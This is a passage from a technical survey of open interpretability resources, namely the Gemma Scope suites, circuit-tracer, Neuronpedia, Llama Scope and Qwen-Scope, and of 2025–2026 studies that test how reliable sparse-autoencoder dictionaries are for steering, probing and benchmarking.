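Gemma Scope's largest restriction for circuit research was that it provided transcoders only for the 2B base model. With the same number of active features, these transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP outputs did, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues could not say why. Transcoders might suit larger or more modern models less well, Gemma Scope's new training method might help SAEs more, or one of the two teams might have made a mistake. Still, Gemma 2 2B was the obvious choice for anyone who wanted to trace features through a modern model without training transcoders.

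### Gemma Scope 2

The second suite filled most of these gaps. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, dated September 16, 2025) describes dictionaries for Gemma 3, which comes in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind announced the release on December 19. All ten models, five base and five chat, have SAEs at three sites in every layer and a transcoder for every MLP. Four layers of each model have a wider choice of dictionaries, including residual-stream SAEs with about a million features.

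Google DeepMind said in its public announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) that the project trained over a trillion parameters and stored about 110 petabytes of data. That is about five times the storage of the first suite. The company believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory.

The second suite used a more careful method for chat models. For the first suite, the team had taken ordinary documents and added the markers that surround a user's message and the model's reply. For the second, McDougall and colleagues collected real user prompts from two public datasets, had the Gemma models answer them, and adjusted the base SAEs to fit the resulting activations. Starting from the base SAEs saved computation and made it easier to compare a feature before and after chat training.

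McDougall and colleagues also added a direct linear path from the transcoder's input to its output, called a skip connection. Some of what an MLP does is linear, meaning that it rotates or rescales its input, and an ordinary transcoder uses features to reproduce this. The skip connection can handle the linear part instead, which leaves the features free to describe the rest. It improved reconstruction, and they released versions with and without it.

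One gap remains. Cross-layer transcoders, the kind that Goodfire tested on GPT-2 small, exist only for the 270M and 1B models. They produce simpler attribution graphs, because a feature that persists through ten layers can appear once instead of ten times. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this on Gemma 3, illustrating it with one prompt to the 1B chat model. But such a transcoder needs a separate decoder for every pair of a layer it reads and a layer it helps to predict. For a model with L layers, the number is

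decoders = L × (L + 1) ÷ 2

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a cross-layer transcoder for it needs 351 decoders. The 27B model has 62 layers and would need 1,953, each producing much longer activation vectors. Ordinary transcoders need only one decoder per layer. McDougall and colleagues reduced computation by using only active features and saved time by starting from already trained single-layer dictionaries, but they still had to spread the parameters across the memory of many chips.

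Academics can now trace features through a model with 27 billion parameters, though less neatly than through one with a billion. They are also limited by computation. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the DeepMind team suggests that circuit researchers may prefer transcoders with 16,000 features to those with 262,000, especially on the bigger models, because the amount of computation can become very large. The team also says it had by then given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

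### How circuit-tracer works

To find a circuit with a dictionary, researchers still have to calculate how thousands of features affect each other, discard the unimportant ones, and display the rest. In March 2025, Anthropic described how it did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and on May 29 it released a free library, circuit-tracer, that applies the method to open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two members of the company's fellowship programme. Hanna had earlier led the greater-than study of GPT-2 small.

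The first supported models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Anthropic used the Gemma Scope transcoders for the Gemma graphs. An academic who followed the tutorial was therefore applying Anthropic's method to Google's model with Google's dictionary. They had no access to the Claude models for which Anthropic had developed the method.

In *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the user gives the library a model, a transcoder for each of its MLPs, and a prompt. The library runs the prompt and picks the most likely next tokens, stopping at ten or when they account for 95% of the probability. It then holds constant the factors that rescale activations between layers and the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each earlier token. This makes the total input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and transcoder errors.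 The library can calculate all the contributions to one feature in a single backward pass, whereas an older method had to switch off each active feature in turn and rerun the model.

The full graph is too dense to read, so the library prunes it. In Hanna and colleagues' example, it keeps enough nodes to account for 80% of the influence on the output, and enough edges for 95%. The user then reads the passages in which each remaining feature is most active, labels the features, and groups those that seem to do the same job. The user can test this interpretation by changing the features' strengths and watching the output.

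In one example, Hanna and colleagues traced Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Anthropic had found that its own models first computed "Texas" and then "Austin". In Gemma, Hanna and colleagues found a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and the answer, and a similar prompt about Oakland gave them California features. On the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength. This lowered the probability of "Austin" from 44% to 9% and made "Sacramento" the top answer at 30%.

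This is good evidence that the features represent states and can control the answer, but weaker evidence about how much they normally contribute, because features rarely or never take such extreme values in ordinary text. In a second example, Hanna and colleagues suppressed features for Spanish while Gemma completed a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, and the model continued in English.

The method holds attention patterns fixed, so it cannot explain why a head attended to one word rather than another, which is a large part of what Wang and colleagues explained in the indirect-object circuit. When much of the influence passes through error nodes, the graph may omit important steps. Each graph covers only one prompt, and Hanna and colleagues know of no established way to combine many graphs into an account of a whole task. Researchers still label and group the features mostly by hand.

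### Which models the library supports

Circuit-tracer can run on modest hardware. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B, which Google's Colab service offers for free, and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. This takes some care, because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model. To extend the library to Qwen, for example, Hanna trained transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, each with 163,840 features. Qwen3 14B has 40 layers, and its activations contain 5,120 numbers, so

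2 × 163,840 × 5,120 × 40 ≈ 67 billion parameters

That is nearly five times the size of the model. The library keeps the decoders on disk and loads parts of them as needed.

By November 2025, these transcoders covered five Qwen3 sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier open-source work on feature circuits had 2 billion. Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic, who had both worked on the library, then used the Qwen3 transcoders for *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study that required several sizes of the same model family. Hanna and colleagues also provided cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which Google and Meta had not provided.

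Support widened again in 2026, when Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced a version that, after a short setup, works with any model in Transformers, the standard library for open-weight models (*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). In April it gained support for another type of transcoder, which a team at Meta had trained. The PyPI page for version 0.5.0, uploaded from a copy of the main project, also lists all sizes of Gemma 3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B.

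Chanin and colleagues removed a programming obstacle, but "any model" applies only to the software. A graph still requires a transcoder for every MLP, so a researcher who wants to study a model without transcoders must first pay to train them.

### Neuronpedia, the shared viewer

Most people look at these features on Neuronpedia, a website created in 2023 by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. Each feature has a page showing the passages in which it is most active, the tokens it promotes, and usually a label written by a language model. Visitors can search for a concept, test a feature on their own text, or strengthen it and see how the model's replies change. They can also generate attribution graphs without writing code or owning a GPU, and share them as links. In March 2025, Lin made the site's code open source and released about four terabytes of its data.

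DeepMind used Neuronpedia for its public demonstrations of both Gemma Scope suites, and Anthropic used it for circuit-tracer. By January 2026, users could browse over 64 million features there from Gemma Scope 2 alone. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, August 2025) presented a joint review of circuit tracing by staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research, the non-profit group behind Neuronpedia. The review came with open cross-layer transcoders and code for training more.

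A shared viewer like Neuronpedia saves researchers a great deal of repeated work. To make a feature page, someone has to run the model over a large body of text, record where each feature is active, and pay for a language model to write the labels. Readers can also check a published claim about a feature by opening its page. But the site makes some models much easier to study than others. In November 2026, it listed 43 models, counting base and chat versions separately, of which 21 were Gemma models, 12 were Qwen and three were Llama. The list still included GPT-2 small and Pythia 70M. The site depends on grants and donations, and Anthropic is among its supporters.

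By 2026, Neuronpedia also hosted tools that do not rely on dictionaries. These include Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, and a browser for over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

### Dictionaries from universities, volunteers and Alibaba

In October 2024, less than three months after Google's Gemma Scope, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai released Llama Scope, a complete suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It has 256 dictionaries, with SAEs at three sites and a transcoder in each of 32 layers, all in two sizes. The team also released its training tools, and hoped to spare others from training the same SAEs again. Llama Scope shows that a well-equipped university group can produce a full suite for a model of moderate size. It included transcoders for a model four times as large as the one Google had provided them for. OpenMOSS later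 made dictionaries for a version of the same Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step.

The Fudan team has also worked on the missing explanation of attention. It extended Anthropic's graphs with a second kind of dictionary, which breaks attention into features, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). For each attention feature, the graph shows which earlier features caused attention from one word to another. In April 2026, Neuronpedia offered these graphs for only one model, Qwen3 1.7B.

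Smaller releases often cover one layer or one site. Goodfire published an SAE for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than any in Gemma Scope. EleutherAI made SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Individual researchers have trained many others. For example, David Chanin trained SAEs for Qwen 3.5 and OLMo 3, and Andy Arditi trained SAEs for GPT-OSS. The OLMo dictionaries are especially useful for questions about training, because OLMo's training data are public.

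In spring 2026, Alibaba became the second large company to release a suite of SAEs for its own open-weight models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the company's Qwen Team, covers seven models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Two of them are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The suite has 14 groups of residual-stream SAEs covering every layer, for a total of 544 SAEs when each layer and sparsity setting is counted separately. Alibaba trained them on text from its private pretraining data, so outsiders cannot repeat the training exactly.

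The Qwen Team built Qwen-Scope largely to improve its models. In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a strongly active feature for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the model then replied entirely in English. Residual-stream SAEs suit this kind of work and also let academics look for features throughout a recent model. They are less suitable for attribution graphs because Qwen-Scope has no transcoders to connect the features across MLPs. Researchers who want to trace circuits in Qwen still use the transcoders that Hanna trained for Qwen3.

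In November 2026, Neuronpedia had no suite of SAEs from Google for the newer Gemma 4 models. The Gemma 4 SAEs on the site came from Decode Research, which released them in May (Neuronpedia, *Gemma 4 SAEs*, 2026). Each new model needs new dictionaries, and the company that made them for earlier models may not continue to do so.

| Release | Maker | Models covered | Transcoders for every layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
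| Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, May 2024 | Anthropic | One layer of a closed model; dictionaries withheld | No |
| GPT-4 dictionary, June 2024 | OpenAI | One layer of a closed model; dictionary withheld, GPT-2 small versions released | No |
| Gemma Scope, July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B and 9B in full; 9B chat and 27B in part | Only for 2B |
| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes |
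| Circuit-tracer transcoders, 2025 | Anthropic fellows | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | Yes; cross-layer for Gemma and Llama |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 270M to 27B, base and chat | Yes; cross-layer for 270M and 1B |
| Qwen-Scope, April 2026 | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | No |
| Gemma 4 SAEs, May 2026 | Decode Research | Gemma 4 | No |

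Researchers now combine these releases in a single study. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) examines 11 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. It uses transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Hanna's Qwen3 set, cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B (with their maker's permission), and some that the researchers trained themselves. Few university groups could have paid to train all of these, so the released dictionaries made a comparison across three model families possible. Relying on shared releases also means that a flaw in a popular suite could affect many studies at once.

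## 2025 and 2026: what tests of the shared dictionaries found

Ten papers that use the same dictionary are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Suppose ten teams each train a dictionary for the same model, and each dictionary has a 20% chance of lacking a feature that the model has. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten lack it is about one in ten million. If all ten teams download the same dictionary, that chance is 20%, and readers could mistake the teams' agreement for a fact about the model.

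Failures are just as hard to interpret. If a feature labelled "baseball" does not make a model write about baseball, the cause may be the SAE method, the particular dictionary, the label, or the researcher's choice of feature. SAEs did poorly in several large tests in 2025, most of which used Gemma Scope. Later studies traced part of the failure to labels and feature choice, but simpler methods still mostly perform better.

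### AxBench: detecting concepts and steering models

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on each of two tasks, concept detection and steering. Detection means recognizing from a model's activations whether a text contains a concept, and steering means changing the activations so that the model writes about the concept. The tests used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each. The SAEs came from Google's Gemma Scope, which had none for the 2B chat model, so the researchers used those for the 2B base model.

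For each layer, Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. They assembled 144 training examples for each concept, half of which GPT-4o mini had written to include the concept. Most of the competing methods learned from these examples, but for the SAE they used the feature whose label had supplied the concept.

The test measured detection as the chance that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The SAE features averaged 0.695. Difference-in-means, whose direction is the average activation of texts with the concept minus the average of texts without it, averaged 0.942. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

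The word counts did so well partly because the examples were artificial. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, while Gemma wrote most of the texts without it, so a method trained on them could learn to tell them apart by style. To make this harder, Wu and colleagues added test texts in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in a different sense.

Much of the SAE's deficit came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the best feature for each concept from the whole dictionary, the average rose to 0.917. Gemma Scope usually contained a feature that detected the concept well, but often it was not the feature with the matching label.

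Steering was a different matter. A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response with ratings of 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. Telling the model in the prompt to include the concept averaged 0.894. LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, averaged 0.615, difference-in-means 0.239, and the SAE features 0.165. SAE features chosen with the labelled examples averaged 0.157, so the features that were better at detecting concepts were no better at steering.

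The comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair, because companies train chat models to follow instructions. The comparison with difference-in-means is more informative, because that method also adds a single direction to the activations. But difference-in-means learned its direction from the concept's description, while the SAE relied on a label that might be wrong. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAE's poor performance is partly due to the automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

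### Features that detect and features that steer

A feature can be active whenever a concept appears without causing the model to write about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give the example of a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary", instead of writing about primary things. Amplifying a layer 22 feature for "hair", by contrast, produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. In random samples of features from every layer of the 2B and 9B models, those in early layers mostly reflected the input, those in late layers mostly affected the output, and few did both.

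Labels based on the texts that activate a feature are therefore a poor guide to steering. Arad and colleagues proposed an output score instead. They amplify a feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much this promotes the tokens the feature's direction favours. Computing the score takes one run of the model and no labelled data. They then repeated the AxBench steering test on the 9B chat model, keeping only features with high output scores.

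| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered features with the original AxBench scores. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the improvement came from a different sample of instructions or from an unstable judge. Repeating the experiment without the filter nearly tripled the score at layer 31, which is a reason to be cautious about any single AxBench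 figure.

The filter removes concepts along with their features. In random samples, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The LoRA and prompting scores still include the removed concepts, so the last three rows do not compare methods on the same concepts.

The output-score filter may not carry over to other models either. *From Input to Output* (2026) applies it to 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and compares it with a newer filter, based on a language model's description of what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. Across the trade-off between steering score and share of concepts kept, the newer filter did 30.5% better than the output-score filter and 23.2% better than no filter, so the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

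Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the features' labels with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from these forums and looked for Gemma Scope features whose activity in a post predicted its tags. After removing rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches. They then steered the chat model with these features at two layers, one of which they had not used to develop the method. On several forums the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still scored higher. A random sample of 100 features with Neuronpedia's own labels scored about as poorly as in the original test.

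This is good evidence that some of AxBench's result reflected Neuronpedia's labels rather than the dictionary. It does not show that a typical Gemma Scope feature steers well, since Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. Their concepts were also easier. Prompting scored higher with the new labels too, perhaps because "baseball" is simpler to write about than a typical automatic label. But on whether responses included the concept, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed, which easier concepts alone would not explain.

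*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering under any existing ranking method it tested. Beyond some point, features with little effect or the opposite effect outweighed the useful ones.

### Whether features make better probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. Probing is a fair test of whether SAEs are useful. If a dictionary splits activations into meaningful concepts, a probe should need only a few of them, which should help most when data are scarce or unreliable.

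In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested dictionary features as inputs to classifiers on 113 datasets with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, the suite from Fudan University. For each text, they converted the activation at the last token into features, kept the 16 or 128 whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained on the raw activation.

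With enough SAE probes to choose from, one will beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's existing options improved results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test performance. They also reduced the training data to as few as two examples and, in other trials, made one class rare. SAE probes brought no meaningful gain at any setting. When they gave some training examples wrong labels, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better.

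SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, the probe had to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single Gemma Scope feature scored 0.99 in English, on the same scale that AxBench used for detection, but only 0.64 on French translations. The feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Its label mentions living rooms but not this difference between the languages.

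The choice of baseline can reverse such results. Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that these probes beat a last-token baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. When the baseline could also combine information from all tokens, the figure dropped to 8.7%.

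Features were more useful for finding problems in the data. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and its output often conflicted with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three large language models classified 25% of a sample of those labels as wrong. On the mislabelled examples, the single feature was more accurate than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that the ordinary probe could also reveal such errors, though features come with ready-made labels and example texts that make the search easier.

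They also tested SAEs of eight designs, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The main result also held for a different team's dictionaries on a Llama model, so it is unlikely to be specific to Gemma Scope.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion about its own dictionaries in March 2025. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Probes built on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which did very well. Partly because of this result, the team decided to do less fundamental research on SAEs.

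These tests all concern known concepts for which researchers had labelled examples. A researcher can use such examples to compute a direction for the concept directly, so an SAE has little to add. People usually use a dictionary to find out what a model represents when they do not already know, and probing tests provide little evidence of how well it does this.

### SAEBench and the noise in its scores

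Researchers need to compare many dictionaries on the same tests to find out whether a disappointing result comes from one dictionary or from SAEs in general. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, a set of eight measures, for this purpose. They scored some Gemma Scope dictionaries, but for their main comparison they trained over 200 SAEs, in seven designs, on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. They trained all of these SAEs in the same way, so differences in score were more likely to reflect the design.

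SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on other measures. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, whose training requires small groups of features to reconstruct the activation on their own, so that it keeps broad concepts as well as narrow ones. It reconstructed activations less well than some competitors but did best on five of the eight measures, including feature absorption. With absorption, for example, a feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them but inactive on the rest, because more specific features activate instead. A label based on the feature's most active examples would not reveal these exceptions.

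Absorption got worse in larger dictionaries for nearly every design, though larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had features that were easier to label. Researchers who borrow the largest available dictionary may therefore get features with more unexplained gaps. The results also depended on the language model. On Pythia 160M, the Matryoshka design lost its advantage on one of the main measures. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a model this small represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

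David Chanin, one of the authors of SAEBench, later checked whether its scores could be trusted. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on a single Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random choices within the test. Because the dictionary stayed the same, any variation was noise. For two single runs to differ reliably, their scores must differ by about

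3.93 × (standard deviation between runs)

In a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, the standard deviation was 0.002 when the probe used five features, so a difference of 0.008 is enough to tell two dictionaries apart. Another test, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the features most important for one category and checks that classifiers for the other categories still work. With 50 features switched off, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021, so two dictionaries would have to differ by 0.083, which is almost as large as the average score.

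Chanin also found that this test and a related one, spurious correlation removal, gave lower scores to dictionaries with more training when 500 features were switched off, so an untrained dictionary would have scored better than a trained one. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. Both were among the five measures on which the Matryoshka design had done best, so the evidence for that design now comes mainly from the other three.

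Even measures with little noise can favour the wrong quality. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and tested whether they separated different senses of a word, such as outer "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth. The original SAE design did best, ahead of the one Gemma Scope uses, but in SAEBench the original design did worse than the others on five of eight measures. When a paper cites one benchmark to show that its dictionary is good, that benchmark may be one that suits the dictionary.

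### Changing the seed or scrambling the model

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that a dictionary's features depend partly on the seed, which determines the random numbers training starts from. If a dictionary lists the concepts a model really uses, training it again with another seed should give much the same list. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and only about 30% of the features were shared. The problem also appeared in other models and designs, to varying extents. They recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up activations and not as a complete list of what the model represents.

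A feature that appears in only one training run may still be real. A feature's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, since training with another seed might have found it. Most users of Gemma Scope cannot easily check whether another seed would find a missing feature, because the versions of each dictionary differ in sparsity and were not designed as repeated runs with different seeds.

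The random seed can also determine which training method seems best. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design on Gemma 2 2B, each with three seeds. On nine of the benchmark scores, a different variant came first with each seed. A team that trained each variant only once could have published a clear ranking that was mostly due to chance.

A more drastic check replaces the language model's weights with random numbers. Such a model has learned nothing, so a dictionary trained on it cannot reveal learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained their own SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features from each SAE and to predict from each label which tokens would activate the feature.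 In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest model than in the largest.

This is possible because text has structure of its own. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that word. The label "active on the word *river*" is then accurate but reveals nothing about what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for more abstract concepts would, while those in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

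*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes part of the dictionary instead of the language model. In some SAEs, either the encoder or the decoder directions kept their random starting values throughout training. Probes using the best five features from these SAEs came within 3% to 8% of probes using fully trained SAEs. A dictionary this large offers many chances to find a few directions that correlate with a given property, even if half of it is random.

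These checks weaken the evidence from labels and probing scores, but they do not weaken evidence from interventions in the same way. When Hanna and colleagues swapped Texas features for California features, Gemma answered "Sacramento". Their evidence was the features' effect on the output, and a random direction would be very unlikely to produce that answer.

### Changing the text or fine-tuning the model

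A dictionary can also fail on text unlike its training data. Gemma Scope, for example, is weak on multilingual text. Lieberum and colleagues found that its dictionaries harmed the model's predictions least on DeepMind's mathematics problems, perhaps because these are so formulaic. A researcher who used only these dictionaries to compare how Gemma handles mathematics and French might find cleaner features for mathematics and attribute the difference to the model rather than the dictionaries.

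The "living room" feature fits this pattern. Gemma may represent the English and French phrases separately at that layer, or the dictionary may have been trained on too little French text to learn a feature that covers both. Training a second dictionary on multilingual text would help decide between these explanations.

Gemma Scope's base-model dictionaries preserved the chat model's predictions nearly as well as the chat dictionaries did, even though they reconstructed its activations less accurately. But average prediction error can barely change when a dictionary lacks a rare but important feature. If the missing feature matters on one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens rises by 2, the average loss rises by only 0.0002.

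The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of training on real conversations, because both sets of dictionaries were trained on the same kind of documents. DeepMind's harmful-intent study is a better test. Training dictionaries on chat data closed about half of the gap to linear probes, though the probes still performed better. Part of the gap was therefore due to the dictionaries' training data, and a fair test of SAEs on conversations needs dictionaries trained on conversations.

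Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries adjusted to real chats, but most of the 2026 studies of steering and benchmark noise still used Gemma 2. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used the new suite to study another kind of mismatch, between the original dictionary and a fine-tuned model. Chopra fine-tuned the 1B chat model of Gemma 3 separately on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, never fell below 0.96. But when Chopra passed the same activations through the original Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, the similarity between the lists of feature strengths fell as low as 0.557, in layer 22 after training on 2,000 examples of a logical reasoning task. After safety training it was 0.707.

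A toy example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine similarity between the two activations is 99 ÷ 101, or 0.98, because the large first number has not changed. An SAE's encoder can subtract this constant part and respond to what remains, which has gone from 1 to −1. If the dictionary has one feature for each sign, the feature list changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.

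Chopra concludes that fine-tuning alters the model's internal concepts much more than raw activations suggest. The drop may instead mean that the dictionary no longer fits, since a small shift can push many features across the threshold at which they become active. The two similarity figures are not enough to show which explanation is right. In either case, researchers who use a model's dictionary on a fine-tuned version cannot assume that its features and labels still apply. Chopra's results do not confirm or overturn the earlier tests of steering and probing, which would have to be repeated with the new suite.

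### Checking a paper that uses a borrowed dictionary

How much checking a paper needs depends on its claim. If researchers change a feature and the model's output changes as they predicted, it matters little that another seed might not have found that feature. A claim that the model *lacks* a concept, or that it has exactly five features for one, depends heavily on the dictionary. Readers can look for the following:

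- The paper should identify the exact dictionary, including the layer, site, size and sparsity setting. Gemma Scope offers several versions for each site, so repeating the main result with a second one costs little. A claim about a missing feature needs at least that, and preferably a dictionary trained with another seed.
- If the study uses a chat model, a fine-tuned model or text in another language, the researchers should report how well the dictionary reconstructs activations on *that* model and *that* text. The published average for web pages is not a substitute.
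- Someone should have tested the label on new examples, including texts where the feature ought to be silent. For a concept, useful trials are a translation, a synonym and the same word in another sense. Anyone can try a few of these on the feature's Neuronpedia page.
- Simple methods should have had the same information. If the researchers used 100 labelled texts to choose a feature, they should also have used those texts to compute a difference-in-means direction or train an ordinary probe. For steering, they should report what a plain instruction in the prompt achieves.
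- An intervention needs a control, such as changing randomly chosen features by the same amount. The paper should also say how the strength compares with the feature's normal range, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model.
- High scores for automatic labels mean more if the researchers also report the score for a model with random weights.
- When two methods or dictionaries score within a few hundredths of each other, the paper should show the variation between repeated runs. If a language model judged the outputs, the judging needs repeating too.

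## 2019 to 2026: which models are studied and how far they lag behind the best

Most of the 2025 and 2026 tests of shared dictionaries used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Finding out whether the rest of the field works at that scale requires counting papers. One team did this for papers about model internals, but its data end in 2024. Later counts are much larger but cover all language research or all of science, so they are weaker evidence about circuit research.

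### A count of 184 papers on model internals

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, started from the 411 works that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues cite in their primer on transformer language models. They removed surveys, software reports, works from before 2019, and papers that studied only closed models, custom models or designs other than the transformer. This left 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest open-weight model and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

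In February 2023 Meta released the first Llama models, which were much more capable than most earlier open-weight models. Yet in 60.6% of the papers from that month onwards, the largest model scored below 40%. Only a small group of papers studied models that scored 70% or more. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared sizes year by year:

size ratio = median size of open-weight models released ÷ median size of the largest model in each paper

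The ratio rose from 2.7 in 2019–2020 to 10.3 in 2024. Researchers were moving to larger models, but more slowly than developers were.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute the use of weak models partly to how few capable open-weight models existed before 2023. They infer that engineering and hardware may also have held researchers back, because most kept using weak models after better ones came out. A well-equipped laboratory can run a model with 70 billion parameters on its own GPUs, but a much larger model has to be split across several machines, and the code for reading and changing activations has to work with the split.

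The inference is reasonable, but the count cannot confirm it. A paper from spring 2023 may report experiments from 2022, before the first Llama. Some researchers choose a weak model on purpose, for example to test a new method on a known circuit in GPT-2 small. Neither group of researchers was short of hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also had a reason to emphasize hardware, because their paper introduced the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that runs large models for researchers.

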